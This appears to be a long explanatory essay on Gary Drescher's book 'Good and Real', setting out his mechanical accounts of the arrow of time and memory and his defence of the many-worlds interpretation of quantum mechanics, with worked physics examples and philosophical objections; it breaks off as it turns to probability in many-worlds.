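# Gary Drescher on many-worlds quantum mechanics and the arrow of time in "Good and Real"

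## Gary Drescher's book and its picture of a mechanical universe

*Good and Real: Demystifying Paradoxes from Physics to Ethics* is a philosophy book by the computer scientist Gary L. Drescher, which MIT Press published in May 2006. Drescher asks how people can be conscious, make genuine choices and have ethical reasons for them if the universe is a kind of machine, in which everything follows from a fixed set of physical laws. Many scientists suspect that the universe is like that, and many people suspect that consciousness and choice would then be illusions. Drescher agrees that the universe is mechanical but holds that consciousness and choice are still real.

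Two of the book's eight chapters concern physics. In "Going without the Flow," Drescher explains why time seems to flow and why it has a direction. In "Quantum Certainty," he defends the interpretation of quantum mechanics that the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, now known as the many-worlds interpretation.

Drescher came to these questions from artificial intelligence. He took his doctorate in computer science at MIT in 1989, and his first book, *Made-Up Minds*, is about a program that learns concepts that were not built into it. He modelled the program on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of infancy, and it reproduces several of the early steps by which, according to Piaget, babies come to understand that objects persist. In 1988, MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory issued his memo *Demystifying Quantum Mechanics*, about an artificial universe with deterministic laws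 and quantum-like uncertainty. By the time the journal version appeared, he was working at Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel supercomputers in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He later became an independent scholar and was a visiting fellow at Tufts University's Center for Cognitive Studies.

This background shows in how he argues. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, Drescher sketches computational models of consciousness and choice, and replaces the full mathematics of Everett's theory with a simplified version that a layperson can follow. He usually builds a small mechanical system that has a puzzling feature, then argues that the real universe has that feature for the same reason.

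The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who led the Tufts centre, praised the book on its jacket as "a startling feast of new ideas". Tom Clark also admired it in a 2006 review, likewise titled *Good and Real*, but disclosed that Drescher considered himself an ally of naturalism, the outlook Clark promotes, and had spoken that June at the invitation of the Center for Naturalism. Their praise is weak evidence that the physics is right, because neither man is a physicist and Clark expected that many non-specialists, including himself, would have to reserve judgement.

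### Why the physics comes before choice

Drescher starts with consciousness. In Clark's summary of the chapter "Dust to Lust", a system becomes conscious when it represents things in the world and then also represents its own acts of representing. On this view, consciousness is that recursion, and a sufficiently complex mechanism can carry it out. The chapters on time and quantum mechanics are also in this earlier part of the book. The last third covers choice and ethics. There Drescher describes people as "choice machines", works through Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about prediction, and tries to derive something close to the golden rule from enlightened self-interest.

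Drescher has a good reason for discussing physics before choice. He wants to rule out a familiar defense of free will before he says what choice is. Its defenders can accept that a fully deterministic universe would leave no room for choice, but argue that quantum mechanics, as textbooks usually present it, is not deterministic. On that view, events on the atomic scale happen by chance, and the observer's mind may influence them, which could leave room for choice. If Drescher succeeds, choice has to be something a machine can do, because there is nothing else in the universe to do it.

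The chapter on time makes his task harder. Drescher holds that all moments exist equally, with no moving present that makes each real in turn, so the future exists just as the past does. Clark raises the obvious worry that choosing is pointless if nobody can alter the future. Drescher develops this difficulty fully before offering an answer.

It is less clear how much of that answer depends on the physics. In his 2009 Singularity Summit talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher argued that choice requires neither an exception to determinism nor any randomness, "although a little randomness doesn't hurt". He added that our universe is deterministic enough for his conclusions to apply, whether or not it is fully deterministic. That is a much weaker requirement than the one he tries to meet in "Quantum Certainty". Someone who rejects Everett could still agree that a deterministic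 machine can choose. The physics chapters bear on the further claim that human beings are such machines and that no part of human choice falls outside the machinery.

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at one time fix its state at every other time. The mathematics magazine Plus gives the example of a ball on a pool table. Once a player strikes the ball, Newton's laws fix its path, and anyone who knew the exact strength and angle of the shot could in principle calculate that path in advance. In practice nobody knows these exactly, so people can fail to predict an event even if it is deterministic.

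In the talk Drescher preferred the example of a virtual world inside a computer. The programmer specifies how the world begins and a rule for calculating each moment from the one before. Things change within the world, but the program and the starting conditions fix every event at the outset. The example leaves out half of the definition, though, because a program can be deterministic going forward and still lose information about its past. If it replaces two numbers with their sum and stores only the 7, nothing in its memory shows whether it started from 3 and 4 or from 5 and 2. Under Newton's laws, by contrast, the exact positions and velocities of a set of balls determine both where the balls were a second ago and where they will be a second from now. Drescher's account of time depends on the laws being deterministic in both directions.

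### Chance and the observer in quantum mechanics

Atoms do not seem to behave like pool balls. As Plus points out, no equation predicts when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Physicists can calculate only the probability that it will decay within a given period. Many household smoke detectors contain a speck of americium, a metal whose atoms each have an even chance of decaying within about 430 years. One atom in the speck may decay this afternoon and its neighbour in a thousand years, and on the standard account no earlier difference between them explains this.

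To see where the chance comes in, one needs the idea of a superposition. Physicists describe a system by its quantum state. The state attaches a number, called an amplitude, to each configuration, meaning each complete arrangement that the parts of the system could have. When two or more configurations have amplitudes other than zero, the system is in a superposition of them. *Quantum Mechanics in Plain English*, a primer on Purdue University's physics site, has the homely example of a particle whose state combines being behind the couch with being on the ceiling, with the couch making up 30 percent. (The primer calls this a "mixed" state, a term that physicists normally keep for something else.)

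The 30 percent reflects more than ignorance about where the particle is. If someone has lost her keys and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that they are behind the couch, the keys are still in one definite place, and the number describes only what she knows. But the amplitudes in a superposition can add together or cancel, which affects where the particle is likely to turn up later in ways that ignorance about a definite position could not. Any physical description of the particle therefore has to include both positions.

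As long as nobody measures the particle, its quantum state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which is as deterministic as Newton's laws. But when somebody looks for the particle, she finds it in one place. Textbooks traditionally account for this with a second rule, which says that on measurement the superposition jumps at random to a single outcome, with odds determined by the amplitudes. This supposed jump is called collapse. In the example, the state would collapse to the couch in 30 percent of trials and to the ceiling in the rest.

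The two rules conflict, and this conflict is called the measurement problem. If a camera photographs the room, the Schrödinger equation should apply to the camera as well as to the particle, since the camera also consists of atoms. The equation then yields a superposition of two arrangements. In one, the particle is behind the couch and the camera holds a picture of it there. In the other, the particle is on the ceiling and the camera holds a picture of that. By the same reasoning, a person who looks at the picture becomes part of the superposition too. Yet nobody has ever experienced seeing both pictures at once. Either a collapse happened somewhere between the particle and the person, in which case the theory should include a law for when it happens, or no collapse happened and the single picture she sees needs some other explanation. The traditional textbook rule refers only to "measurement",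 and no equation in the theory distinguishes measurements from other physical processes.

Some people have filled this gap by supposing that collapse occurs when a mind becomes aware of the result. Few physicists hold this view, but it has been popular outside physics. Clark mentions the film *What the Bleep Do We Know*, in which conscious observers have the power to create reality by collapsing the quantum state.

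Collapse would damage Drescher's picture in two ways. If it is random, the universe is not deterministic. If it also requires a conscious observer, then consciousness is a basic ingredient of physics, and Drescher cannot also explain it, as he tries to in "Dust to Lust", as something that ordinary physical parts do when arranged in the right way. The versions of collapse that need no observer threaten only his determinism. Everett's proposal has no collapse, so it would avoid both problems. The Schrödinger equation always holds, the camera and the person really end up in a superposition, and each outcome occurs in its own branch. Plus explains the apparent chance as our ignorance of which of the parallel worlds we are in. The main issue in "Quantum Certainty" is whether Everett's proposal can solve both problems.

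### The direction of time

The difficulty about time arises even on a pool table. Laws are time-symmetric when they permit every process they allow to run in reverse as well. Film two balls as they collide and glance apart, and play the film backwards. The reversed film shows another perfectly good collision, and a viewer has no means of telling which version is the original. The laws of motion share this property, and so, very nearly, do all the basic laws that physicists know. (A few processes involving the weak nuclear force depart from it slightly, but they have nothing to do with why eggs break.)

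However, anyone can tell whether a film of a game's opening shot is running forward or backward. When the film runs forward, fifteen balls scatter from a triangle. In reverse, they roll in from all over the table and come to rest in a triangle. No player has ever seen that happen, even though every collision in the reversed film obeys the laws.

Physicists describe the difference in terms of entropy, which is roughly a system's disorder and measures how many microscopic arrangements fit its large-scale description. Inside Science reports a thought experiment in which a chamber full of bouncing particles connects to a nearly empty chamber of the same size through a tunnel that lets one particle through at a time. If there are a hundred particles, and we consider only which chamber each one is in, exactly one arrangement has them all on the left, while about 10²⁹ arrangements have fifty on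 each side. The even split therefore has far higher entropy. Particles that wander back and forth with no bias toward either side will almost certainly end up close to an even split, because nearly all the arrangements are close to even.

This is only half of an explanation of why entropy rises. Suppose someone opens the apparatus and finds seventy particles on the left and thirty on the right. The count makes it very likely that the split will be more even later. But if the laws are time-symmetric and she has no other information, the same count makes it just as likely that the split was more even earlier, when in fact nearly all the particles were on the left. Counting arrangements therefore doesn't explain why entropy should rise in one direction of time and fall in the other.

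In a LessWrong thread that includes the proposed topic *Rational Education* (2011), a reader who summarised "Going without the Flow" listed three puzzles that Drescher addresses. If the laws of physics are time-symmetric, why does entropy increase in only one direction, why do people perceive time as flowing in a direction, and why do they remember the past and not the future? The two chambers can also illustrate the puzzle about memory. In the Inside Science thought experiment, a rotor in the tunnel turns whenever a particle passes, and a log of its turns shows how the particles were arranged at any time in the past. The particles' present motions determine all future crossings as completely as past ones, but the apparatus has no log of the future crossings.

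## Why time seems to flow and has a direction

In Drescher's view, as Clark explains it, all events sit statically in four-dimensional spacetime (three dimensions of space and one of time), with no "cursor" travelling along the time dimension. Drescher presents this view in "Going without the Flow", subtitled "the frozen stream of time", where he rejects the common idea that the present moves, making each event real only for a while. On his view, tomorrow's breakfast is somewhere else in spacetime, rather like a breakfast in another city, and is just as real. The word "now" only picks out the speaker's position in time, as "here" does in space.

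The main scientific support for static spacetime comes from Einstein's special relativity. Suppose one woman sits on a bench while another walks past her at 1.5 metres per second towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. If each works out which events in Andromeda are happening as they pass, their answers will differ by between four and five days. Neither has made a mistake, and there is no basis in relativity for preferring one answer. But if a single present swept across the universe making events real, the two answers could not both be right.

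Relativity strengthens the case against a moving present, but Newton's physics didn't need one either. Newton wrote of time "flowing equably", but his mechanics requires neither a flow of time nor a distinguished "now", as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *What Makes Time Special?* points out in its discussion of a book by the philosopher Craig Callender. A complete Newtonian description of a pool table gives the position and velocity of every ball at every time, without marking any of those times as the present.

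Static spacetime is a separate claim from determinism, since a static spacetime could include random events, all equally real. It also doesn't give time a direction, just as a road's existing all at once doesn't make one end the start. Drescher therefore has to solve the three puzzles about entropy, flow and memory without a moving present. The puzzle about entropy goes back to the nineteenth century, when Johann Loschmidt objected to Ludwig Boltzmann's account of heat, arguing that laws that work equally well in both directions of time should not produce one-way behaviour.

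### The billiard-ball model

According to readers who have summarised the chapter, Drescher answers with a computer simulation of billiard balls. A few balls are large and fast, a great many are small and slow, and all of them obey the usual time-symmetric laws of collision. (One summary calls the collisions inelastic, but that must be a slip. Inelastic collisions turn some of the energy of motion into heat, and a simulation that tracked only positions and velocities could not get it back when run in reverse. The collisions have to be elastic, so that no energy of motion disappears.)

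At the start, t = 0, the programmer sets each ball's velocity independently of the others. As the simulation runs forward, the large balls plough through the small ones, knocking them aside and speeding them up. Energy spreads from the few large balls to the many small ones, and entropy rises. Played backwards, the simulation looks absurd. Empty lanes open ahead of the large balls, as though in preparation for their arrival, and the small balls close in behind them and slow down.

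When the simulation continues backwards past t = 0, to t = −1, −2, −3 and so on, the disorder starts to rise again instead of falling further. The large balls plough through the small ones and leave lanes behind them, just as they do on the positive side. This happens because running the balls backwards from t = 0 means reversing all their velocities and applying the same laws. The programmer chose the velocities independently, so the reversed velocities are just as haphazard as the originals and lead to the same kind of history.

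In this model entropy rises away from t = 0 on both sides, so Drescher stops using the positive and negative directions to define past and future. He uses "pastward" for the direction towards the special state and "futureward" for the direction away from it. At t = 0 both directions are futureward. At t = +42 only the positive direction is, and at t = −42 only the negative one. People had to revise the word "down" in a similar way when they learned that the earth is round. It came to mean towards the earth's centre rather than one fixed direction throughout space, so people in Britain and New Zealand can both correctly point down in nearly opposite directions.

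### How collisions correlate the balls

Drescher explains the growth of disorder by the correlations that collisions create between the balls. A single collision, not one of his own examples, shows the effect. A ball of mass 10 moving at speed 11 hits a resting ball of mass 1 head-on. The heavy ball continues at 9 and the light one moves ahead at 20. Momentum (mass times velocity) is 110 before the collision and 90 + 20 = 110 afterwards. Kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed) is 605 before and 405 + 200 = 605 afterwards.

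Suppose an observer knows both balls' masses and that the light ball started at rest, but not how fast the heavy ball was moving. Before the collision, she can learn nothing about the heavy ball's speed from the light ball. Afterward, the heavy ball's speed is always 9/20 of the light ball's, so she can work out either speed by measuring the other. If the light ball is moving at 20, for example, the heavy one is moving at 9.

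In the reversed collision, the light ball, moving at 20, hits the heavy ball, moving at 9, from behind. The light ball stops dead and the heavy one speeds up to 11. The laws of physics allow this, but the light ball stops completely only because the two speeds match. Had it come in at 19, it would have kept moving at about 0.8. One such match would not be surprising, but in the reversed film of the whole simulation, small balls repeatedly strike a large one and transfer their energy to it, so many positions and speeds have to match in advance.

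The standard measure of this kind of match is mutual information, the amount by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One reader complained that Drescher relies on the concept but goes to great lengths to avoid the term, which makes his explanation harder to follow and to connect with other work. The complaint is fair, because the standard concept also makes the argument more exact. In symbols, the mutual information of two balls is

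I = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B),

where H(A) and H(B) are the uncertainties about each ball taken separately and H(A, B) is the uncertainty about the pair. Suppose the heavy ball is equally likely to arrive at 11 or at 22. That is one bit of uncertainty, the amount that a single yes-or-no answer removes. The light ball is at rest and adds none. After the collision the heavy ball is moving at 9 or 18 and the light one at 20 or 40, so each has one bit of uncertainty and the separate figures add up to two. Yet one answer still settles the state of both, so the uncertainty about the pair has stayed at one bit. The extra bit is mutual information.

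The same reasoning extends to any number of balls. Under reversible laws, the uncertainty about the whole system never changes, and mutual information cannot be negative. So if the mutual information is zero at t = 0, the sum of the balls' separate uncertainties cannot be lower at any earlier or later time. Disorder therefore grows in both directions from t = 0, provided that the collisions correlate the balls at all.

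This helps with a disagreement between two of the book's readers. One remembered Drescher rejecting the idea that rising entropy gives time its felt direction, and crediting correlations between particles instead. The other agreed about the correlations but added that forming a memory always lowers entropy locally and raises it by more elsewhere. The two accounts largely agree if entropy means the sum of the balls' separate uncertainties, because entropy and correlation then grow by the same amount. That sum is close to what Boltzmann calculated for a thin gas.

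To produce an arrow, the special starting state needs uneven energies as well as independent velocities. Suppose the programmer had drawn the velocities independently at random from the distribution found in a gas at uniform temperature, where large and small balls have the same average energy. Collisions would leave the velocities independent, and the film would look much the same in either direction.

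### Wakes, memory and the feeling of flow

Drescher calls the lane behind a large ball a wake. An observer can tell from a single still frame which direction is pastward, because the lane lies where the ball has been. The small balls behind the large ball have already met it, while those in front have not, so the arrangement of the small balls is correlated with the large ball's earlier positions and not with its later ones. Drescher extends the word "wake" to any local trace that shows which direction is pastward, so a wake is a simple kind of record.

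Drescher describes a memory as a wake in the brain. When a woman sees a red bus, light from the bus changes her brain, leaving a small pocket of order that carries information about the bus. Her body gives off heat in the process, so total entropy still rises. She has no trace of tomorrow's bus for the same reason that the ball has no lane in front of it.

This is compatible with determinism, under which the present state of the world fixes tomorrow's bus as completely as yesterday's. The information about tomorrow is scattered over the exact positions and motions of an enormous number of particles, while much of the information about yesterday is in localized, easily read records such as photographs and footprints.

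A log of the future is possible in principle. If one filmed the two chambers of particles described earlier, with the rotor that logs each crossing, and played the film backwards, the log would be complete before the crossings and would erase itself as they took place. But if someone nudged a single particle in a system that actually ran this way, the crossings would soon stop matching the log. An ordinary log doesn't have this weakness, because if a particle had moved differently, the rotor would have logged that crossing instead. A useful memory has to work whatever happens, without depending on one carefully arranged history.

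The feeling that time flows comes from the same asymmetry. In static spacetime, a woman's noons on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all exist. On Tuesday she remembers Monday and only expects Wednesday, and on Wednesday she remembers both earlier days. At each noon her memories lead up to that moment, so it seems to her that she has just arrived there. Nothing has to move through the series of noons to give her that impression. At every moment she remembers events in only one direction of time, which she calls the past, and she calls the opposite direction the future.

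### Whether the flow is an illusion

Some philosophers think this explains away something real. John Norton, a philosopher of physics, insists in *Time passes* that the passage of time is "a real, objective fact". He gives up the universal present, which he regards as speculation that physics has made less and less credible, but defends the passage of time in one place, which people experience. This is a good answer to the argument from relativity, because the two women disagree about what is happening in Andromeda but agree about the order of events at the bench. *Against the Physicists 3* (2026), an essay that attacks static spacetime, adds that physical theories don't mention passage and so can't be used to disprove it. If everyone experiences passage and no physical theory contradicts the local kind, the burden of proof would seem to fall on those who call it an illusion.

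But the absence of passage from physics also weakens the experience of passage as evidence that time passes. If passage makes no difference to how matter behaves, the particles in people's brains and mouths would have moved the same way without it, and people would still have said, with the same conviction, that time passes. Their saying so is therefore no reason to believe it. A defender of passage could reply that it does affect matter, but then physics should include that effect. This doesn't prove that passage is unreal, but if Drescher's account of memory is right, he can leave passage out without failing to explain anything anyone has reported.

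That account is least developed on the feeling of time passing. Memories explain why a person believes time has passed, but some people say they also feel it passing. In *Passage Flow and the Logic of Temporal Perspectives*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael complains that people describe this feeling in metaphors, such as a "felt whoosh", and that the debate can make little progress without a literal account of what they experience. She explains flow through the differences between a person's perspectives at different times. These differences can exist in a static spacetime, just as the view can differ from one point on a road to the next.

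*Against the Physicists 3* also treats the one-way rise of entropy as evidence against static spacetime, arguing that a static universe should be symmetric in time. This objection is weaker, because something static can still differ from one end to the other, as a wedge of cheese does.

### What explains the special state

In Drescher's model, the direction of time follows from the special state that the programmer gives the balls at t = 0. The real universe also seems to have had a special state, and the model doesn't explain why. The order in an egg came from a hen, the hen got hers from food, the food got it from sunlight, and so on back to the early universe. In his *Arrow of Time FAQ* (2007), the physicist Sean Carroll says that counting arrangements doesn't explain why entropy was ever low, and he thinks the answer has to come from cosmology.

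Philosophers usually call this the "past hypothesis", which Albert (2000) discusses in part of a chapter of *Time and Chance*. *Das Vorbei as future-hypothesis* uses the example of a half-melted block of ice in a warm room. As with the chambers of seventy and thirty particles, counting arrangements alone makes it likely that the ice was more melted earlier and froze by itself. The past hypothesis blocks this conclusion by adding that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The paper calls the hypothesis a "patch", which is a little harsh, but philosophers did add it because the theory gave the wrong past without it.

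The past hypothesis, in this form, is an extra law that treats the two directions of time differently. Drescher's model has no such law and puts the special state in the middle, with a future on each side, so "past" means only the direction in which that state lies. This makes the model a better explanation of why time has a direction at all, but it depends on the special state just as much as the past hypothesis does.

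Recent work suggests that some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. The second law of thermodynamics, which says that entropy does not fall, does not guarantee that a hot bar and a cold bar in contact will settle at one temperature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* explains, Brown and Uffink proposed a further law in 2001, by which isolated systems spontaneously settle into equilibrium. But in 2026 Roberts noted that systems could obey this law in both directions of time, as Drescher's balls do, and argued that thermodynamics also needs something like a special initial condition. López and Lombardi's *The Direction of Time* (2025) describes a "long-cherished hope" that a past hypothesis, together with time-symmetric laws and standard probabilities, will account for every difference between past and future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's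 *The Arrow of Time* mentions philosophers who instead expect a new fundamental law with a built-in direction, and others who suspect that the arrow is a brute fact.

The physicist Julian Barbour has tried to derive a special state without assuming one. In his theory the big bang is "a special point on the time line of the universe", according to a *Scientific American* notice reproduced on Cream & Amber's page for *The Janus Point*, and time has an arrow on each side of it. His simplest models consist of particles that attract one another by Newtonian gravity in unlimited space, with a total energy of zero. A graph of the swarm's size (the average squared distance between its particles, weighted by mass) against time always bends upwards, so in almost every case the swarm shrinks to a single smallest size and then expands forever. The particles are fairly evenly spread near that point and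 gather into clusters on both sides of it.

Nearly every possible history in Barbour's models contains a special state, so nobody has to select one. In Drescher's simulation, by contrast, a state picked at random from all those with the same energy would almost certainly produce no arrow of time. Barbour's result is more ambitious, but it depends on unlimited space, and whether it carries over from these simple models to the real universe is still an open question.

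Physicists also infer from surviving records that the early universe had low entropy, but a lane among the billiard balls is a record only if the balls really did come from the special state. Counting arrangements alone, the lane is more likely to have formed by chance out of an even jumble. In the extreme case, a "Boltzmann brain" forms by chance, complete with memories of things that never happened. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, warn that arguments on this subject easily become circular, using the past hypothesis to justify trusting the records and the records to justify the past hypothesis. They treat the entropy of the universe as a random process with no preferred direction of time, and show that one must separately assume the moment at which its value is known. The second law follows if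 that moment is the big bang, but if it is today, the past looks like a chance fluctuation.

Drescher makes the second kind of assumption when he sets up the balls at t = 0. The usual defence is that the alternative undermines itself, because anyone who believes all records are accidents has no reason to trust the physics that led to that conclusion.

Gołosz (2022), in *Entropy and the Direction of Time*, doubts that even a secure past hypothesis would be enough. He argues that rising entropy cannot explain why there are traces only of the past, why causes affect only the future, or why the past is fixed and the future open. Drescher has a fairly good answer about traces, since wakes show in detail how collisions leave traces on one side only. The model by itself explains much less about causation. Drescher denies that the future is open. In static spacetime it is as fixed as the past, and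 it seems open to people because they have no memories of it.

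## Drescher's case for the many-worlds interpretation

In his 1988 memo, Drescher used an artificial universe to explain quantum mechanics, much as he later used billiard balls to explain time. Its laws are deterministic and local (what happens in a place depends directly only on its immediate surroundings). Yet the universe has what he regarded as the fundamental uncertainty of quantum mechanics.

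That uncertainty comes from a trade-off between observation and interference, which is the adding or cancelling of amplitudes that reach the same configuration by different routes. In Drescher's universe, superposed states interfere only to the extent that no observation distinguishes them. This follows from the laws that govern everything else, without a special law about observation, and he held that the same is true in Everett's theory.

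Drescher gave the artificial universe its own versions of two famous experiments. In the double-slit experiment, physicists send particles one at a time towards a barrier with two slits, and the particles build up a pattern of bands on a screen behind it. If a device records which slit each particle goes through, the bands disappear. The other experiment comes from a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen. Two particles interact and fly apart, and a physicist who measures one can predict the result of measuring the other, however far away it is. Some people have concluded from the double-slit experiment that observers shape matter, and from the separated particles that influences can travel instantly.

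*Good and Real* also simplifies Everett's theory, this time for lay readers. The memo showed how a deterministic universe could look uncertain, but in "Quantum Certainty," according to Clark, Drescher sets out to establish that people actually live in one.

### Why a record stops interference

An interferometer, a standard laboratory device, shows how the trade-off works, though the example is not Drescher's. A photon, or particle of light, meets a half-silvered mirror that gives it two possible paths, A and B. Ordinary mirrors bring the paths together at a second half-silvered mirror, with two detectors, D1 and D2, beyond it. Each half-silvered mirror splits an amplitude into two parts, each 1/√2 times the original. At the second half-silvered mirror, the part that goes from path B to D2 also changes sign.

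The amplitude for each complete route is therefore 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2, except that the route to D2 by path B has −1/2. The two routes to a detector end in the same configuration, so their amplitudes add:

D1: 1/2 + 1/2 = 1

D2: 1/2 − 1/2 = 0

The Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, gives the probability of an outcome as the square of its amplitude. With both paths open, every photon arrives at D1 and none at D2. But if someone blocks path B, the amplitude at D2 becomes 1/2, and a quarter of the photons arrive there. Unblocking B stops photons from reaching D2 again, even though it only adds another way to get there. If each photon took one path and nothing travelled along the other, opening B could not keep a photon on path A away from D2.

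Now suppose an atom beside path A changes state whenever a photon passes it. The two routes to D1 no longer end in the same configuration, because the atom's final state depends on the route. There are now four configurations, and nothing adds or cancels.

| Photon arrives at | Atom | Amplitude | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | changed | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| D1 | unchanged | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| D2 | changed | 1/2 | 1/4 |
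| D2 | unchanged | −1/2 | 1/4 |

Each detector fires with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The atom is a very small wake, Drescher's term for a trace that an interaction leaves behind.

Records can also be partial. If the photon barely disturbs the atom, the atom's two possible states overlap. Let s be the overlap, from 0 for a perfect record to 1 for no record. The photon then reaches D1 with probability (1 + s)/2 and D2 with probability (1 − s)/2, so an overlap of 0.8 sends 90 percent of the photons to D1. This is why Drescher wrote that states interfere "to the extent" that no observation distinguishes them.

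Nobody has to look at the atom, and consciousness plays no part in the calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses in his essay *Distinct Configurations* that configurations are "distinct even if no intelligent entity can ever find out", so long as one particle somewhere is in a different position.

Collapse plays no part in it either. Suppose the photon on path A passes the atom again, and the second encounter exactly reverses the first. The atom returns to its original state, the routes end in the same configurations as before, and every photon arrives at D1. If the atom had collapsed each photon onto a single path, half of them would have arrived at D2. Quantum computers depend on undoing records in this way, because leftover records would spoil their calculations. A defender of collapse can still say that it happens later, when the record is larger.

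### From the interferometer to Everett

Everett saw no reason to stop applying quantum mechanics at any particular size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, he thought the standard theory's chief fault was that it put observers outside the system it described. Such a theory cannot describe the whole universe, because nobody is outside it. This mattered to him because, as he explained in *"Relative State" Formulation of Quantum Mechanics*, he wanted a version of quantum theory that physicists could apply to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

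Everett's solution, which Drescher adopts, is to keep the Schrödinger equation and drop collapse, even for observers. A woman who watches the detectors then joins the superposition. She doesn't notice, because the equation is linear, so each part of the superposition develops just as it would have alone. She remembers D1 firing in one part and D2 firing in the other, but she doesn't remember both in either part. If asked, she says in each part that she saw a single definite result. Everett therefore doesn't need collapse to explain why nobody experiences a superposition.

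The universe as a whole is then deterministic, because the equation fixes all the branches and their amplitudes in advance. The woman still cannot predict "the" result she will see, since different later versions of her will see different results.

Dropping collapse also restores determinism towards the past, which Drescher's account of time requires. A particle with a 30 percent chance of being behind the couch and one with a 60 percent chance can both end up there after collapse, and nothing then shows which probability each one had. The Schrödinger equation never loses information in this way, and it permits branches to merge as well as split. Branches form as parts of the universe become correlated, so their splitting towards the future is also a consequence of the special early state.

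Drescher's artificial universe is neither random nor dependent on minds, yet it produces the same kind of result as the double-slit experiment. It can therefore refute the claim that the experiment proves nature to be random or mind-dependent, but it cannot show that the real universe works the same way. For that, Drescher needs the real Schrödinger equation and evidence that it holds for large things as well as small ones. Physicists have observed interference in molecules of about two thousand atoms, which are still far smaller than a person.

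Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *Good and Real* on his blog in 2009, liked the beginning and end of Drescher's long comparison of Everett with the traditional Copenhagen interpretation, but found the middle dense and thought it added little for the effort. This seems plausible, since the central point takes hardly more arithmetic to explain than the interferometer does. In *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommends Everett for a similar reason, its simplicity. After fifteen years of teaching quantum information, he considers Everett's "crutch" the best one available for most students because it is closest to a plain picture of the equations. He accepts the label "Many-Worlder" only in that limited sense.

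### Locality and Bell's theorem

Drescher's artificial universe has only local interactions, but it includes a version of the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen experiment. This seems to conflict with a theorem the physicist John Bell proved in 1964. Suppose a source emits pairs of photons and sends one photon from each pair to each of two distant laboratories, where it either passes through a polarising filter or stops. Each laboratory sets its filter at random to 0, 60 or 120 degrees. Physicists can prepare the pairs so that both photons always do the same thing when the angles match, but do so in only a quarter of trials when the angles differ.

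Shared instructions from the source, such as "pass at 0, pass at 60, stop at 120", would naturally explain the photons' perfect agreement, but not how often they agree when the angles differ. With three angles and only two possible instructions, at least two angles must have the same one, so the photons would agree for at least one of the three pairs of different angles. They would therefore agree in at least a third of such trials on average, but they actually agree in a quarter. Bell concluded that no theory with purely local influences could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics.

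His reasoning assumes that each measurement has one outcome, but on Everett's view each has two. The physicist in each laboratory branches into one version who saw the photon pass and another who saw it stop, and nothing has to travel between the laboratories for this to happen. The versions pair up only when information from both laboratories comes together. If the angles differed, the pairings in which both photons passed or both stopped have a probability of 1/8 each, and the two mixed pairings have 3/8 each. The photons therefore agree in a quarter of cases, as quantum mechanics predicts.

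Many-worlds still has a non-local feature, though it isn't an influence. Each photon has an even chance of passing at any angle, and no description of the photons separately includes how their results match. The state of the pair contains more than the states of its members, which Blackshaw and Franklin (2026) call non-separability in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*. They report that Blackshaw, Nick Huggett and James Ladyman modelled branching in 2024 and found that it spreads locally, so the only remaining non-locality came from the non-separable starting state. Other Everettians think the whole universe branches at once, but they also deny action at a distance. Drescher's claim of locality therefore holds for interactions, which is what relativity requires.

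### What picks out the branches

The interferometer calculation assumed that the alternatives were path A and path B, but the mathematics does not favour that choice. Physicists can divide a quantum state in endless ways, just as a north-easterly walk can be described as partly north and partly east or simply as north-east. A particle whose spin is "up" along one axis is in an equal superposition of "up" and "down" along another, so anyone who counted each part as a world would find one world or two depending on the axis. One could also divide the state of a cat into parts that each combine a live cat with a dead one. Everettians have to explain why the branches instead contain cats that are either alive or dead.

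Most of them appeal to decoherence, the process by which interference between parts of a superposition becomes negligible. The atom does this to the photon, and a cat's surroundings do it to the cat on an enormous scale. Light and air molecules constantly strike the cat and scatter differently depending on where its body is. Because forces act between things that are close together, the surroundings record positions and shapes rather than superpositions of them. The overlap between the records of a live cat and those of a dead one falls almost at once to nearly zero, and from then on each cat develops as though the other weren't there. By this standard, the two paths in an interferometer become separate worlds only when something records which one the photon took.

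Drescher's trade-off between interference and observation contains the main idea of this answer. But a toy model can hide the difficulty, because any model that begins with a list of configurations, as the interferometer calculation did, already specifies the alternatives. In the real case, Everettians have to derive them from the physics. Blackshaw and Franklin acknowledge that nobody can yet do the full calculation for something like a cat.

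Decoherence is also never complete, so branches have no sharp boundaries and no exact number. Many Everettians therefore treat worlds as patterns in the quantum state. The philosopher David Wallace relies on what he calls "Dennett's criterion", after Daniel Dennett, under which a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict things well. Wallace writes, "A tiger is any pattern which behaves as a tiger." The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a quantum state is a wave in a space with three dimensions for every particle in the universe, and that a theory containing only this wave has no localized objects that could make up a tiger.

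Mulder (2024) examines a different weak point. Wallace picks out the patterns in the quantum state that match patterns familiar from classical physics, and regards them as more real than the rest. Decoherence explains why these patterns are stable, but concluding that they are worlds requires a philosophical assumption. Drescher can accept that assumption more easily than most, because if his mechanical account of consciousness is right, a pattern that works like a brain is conscious, whatever it occurs in.

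### What probability means if everything happens

If a physicist knows that each detector will fire in some branch, it is hard to see what she means by giving D1 a 50 percent chance, or why the chances should be the squares of the amplitudes.

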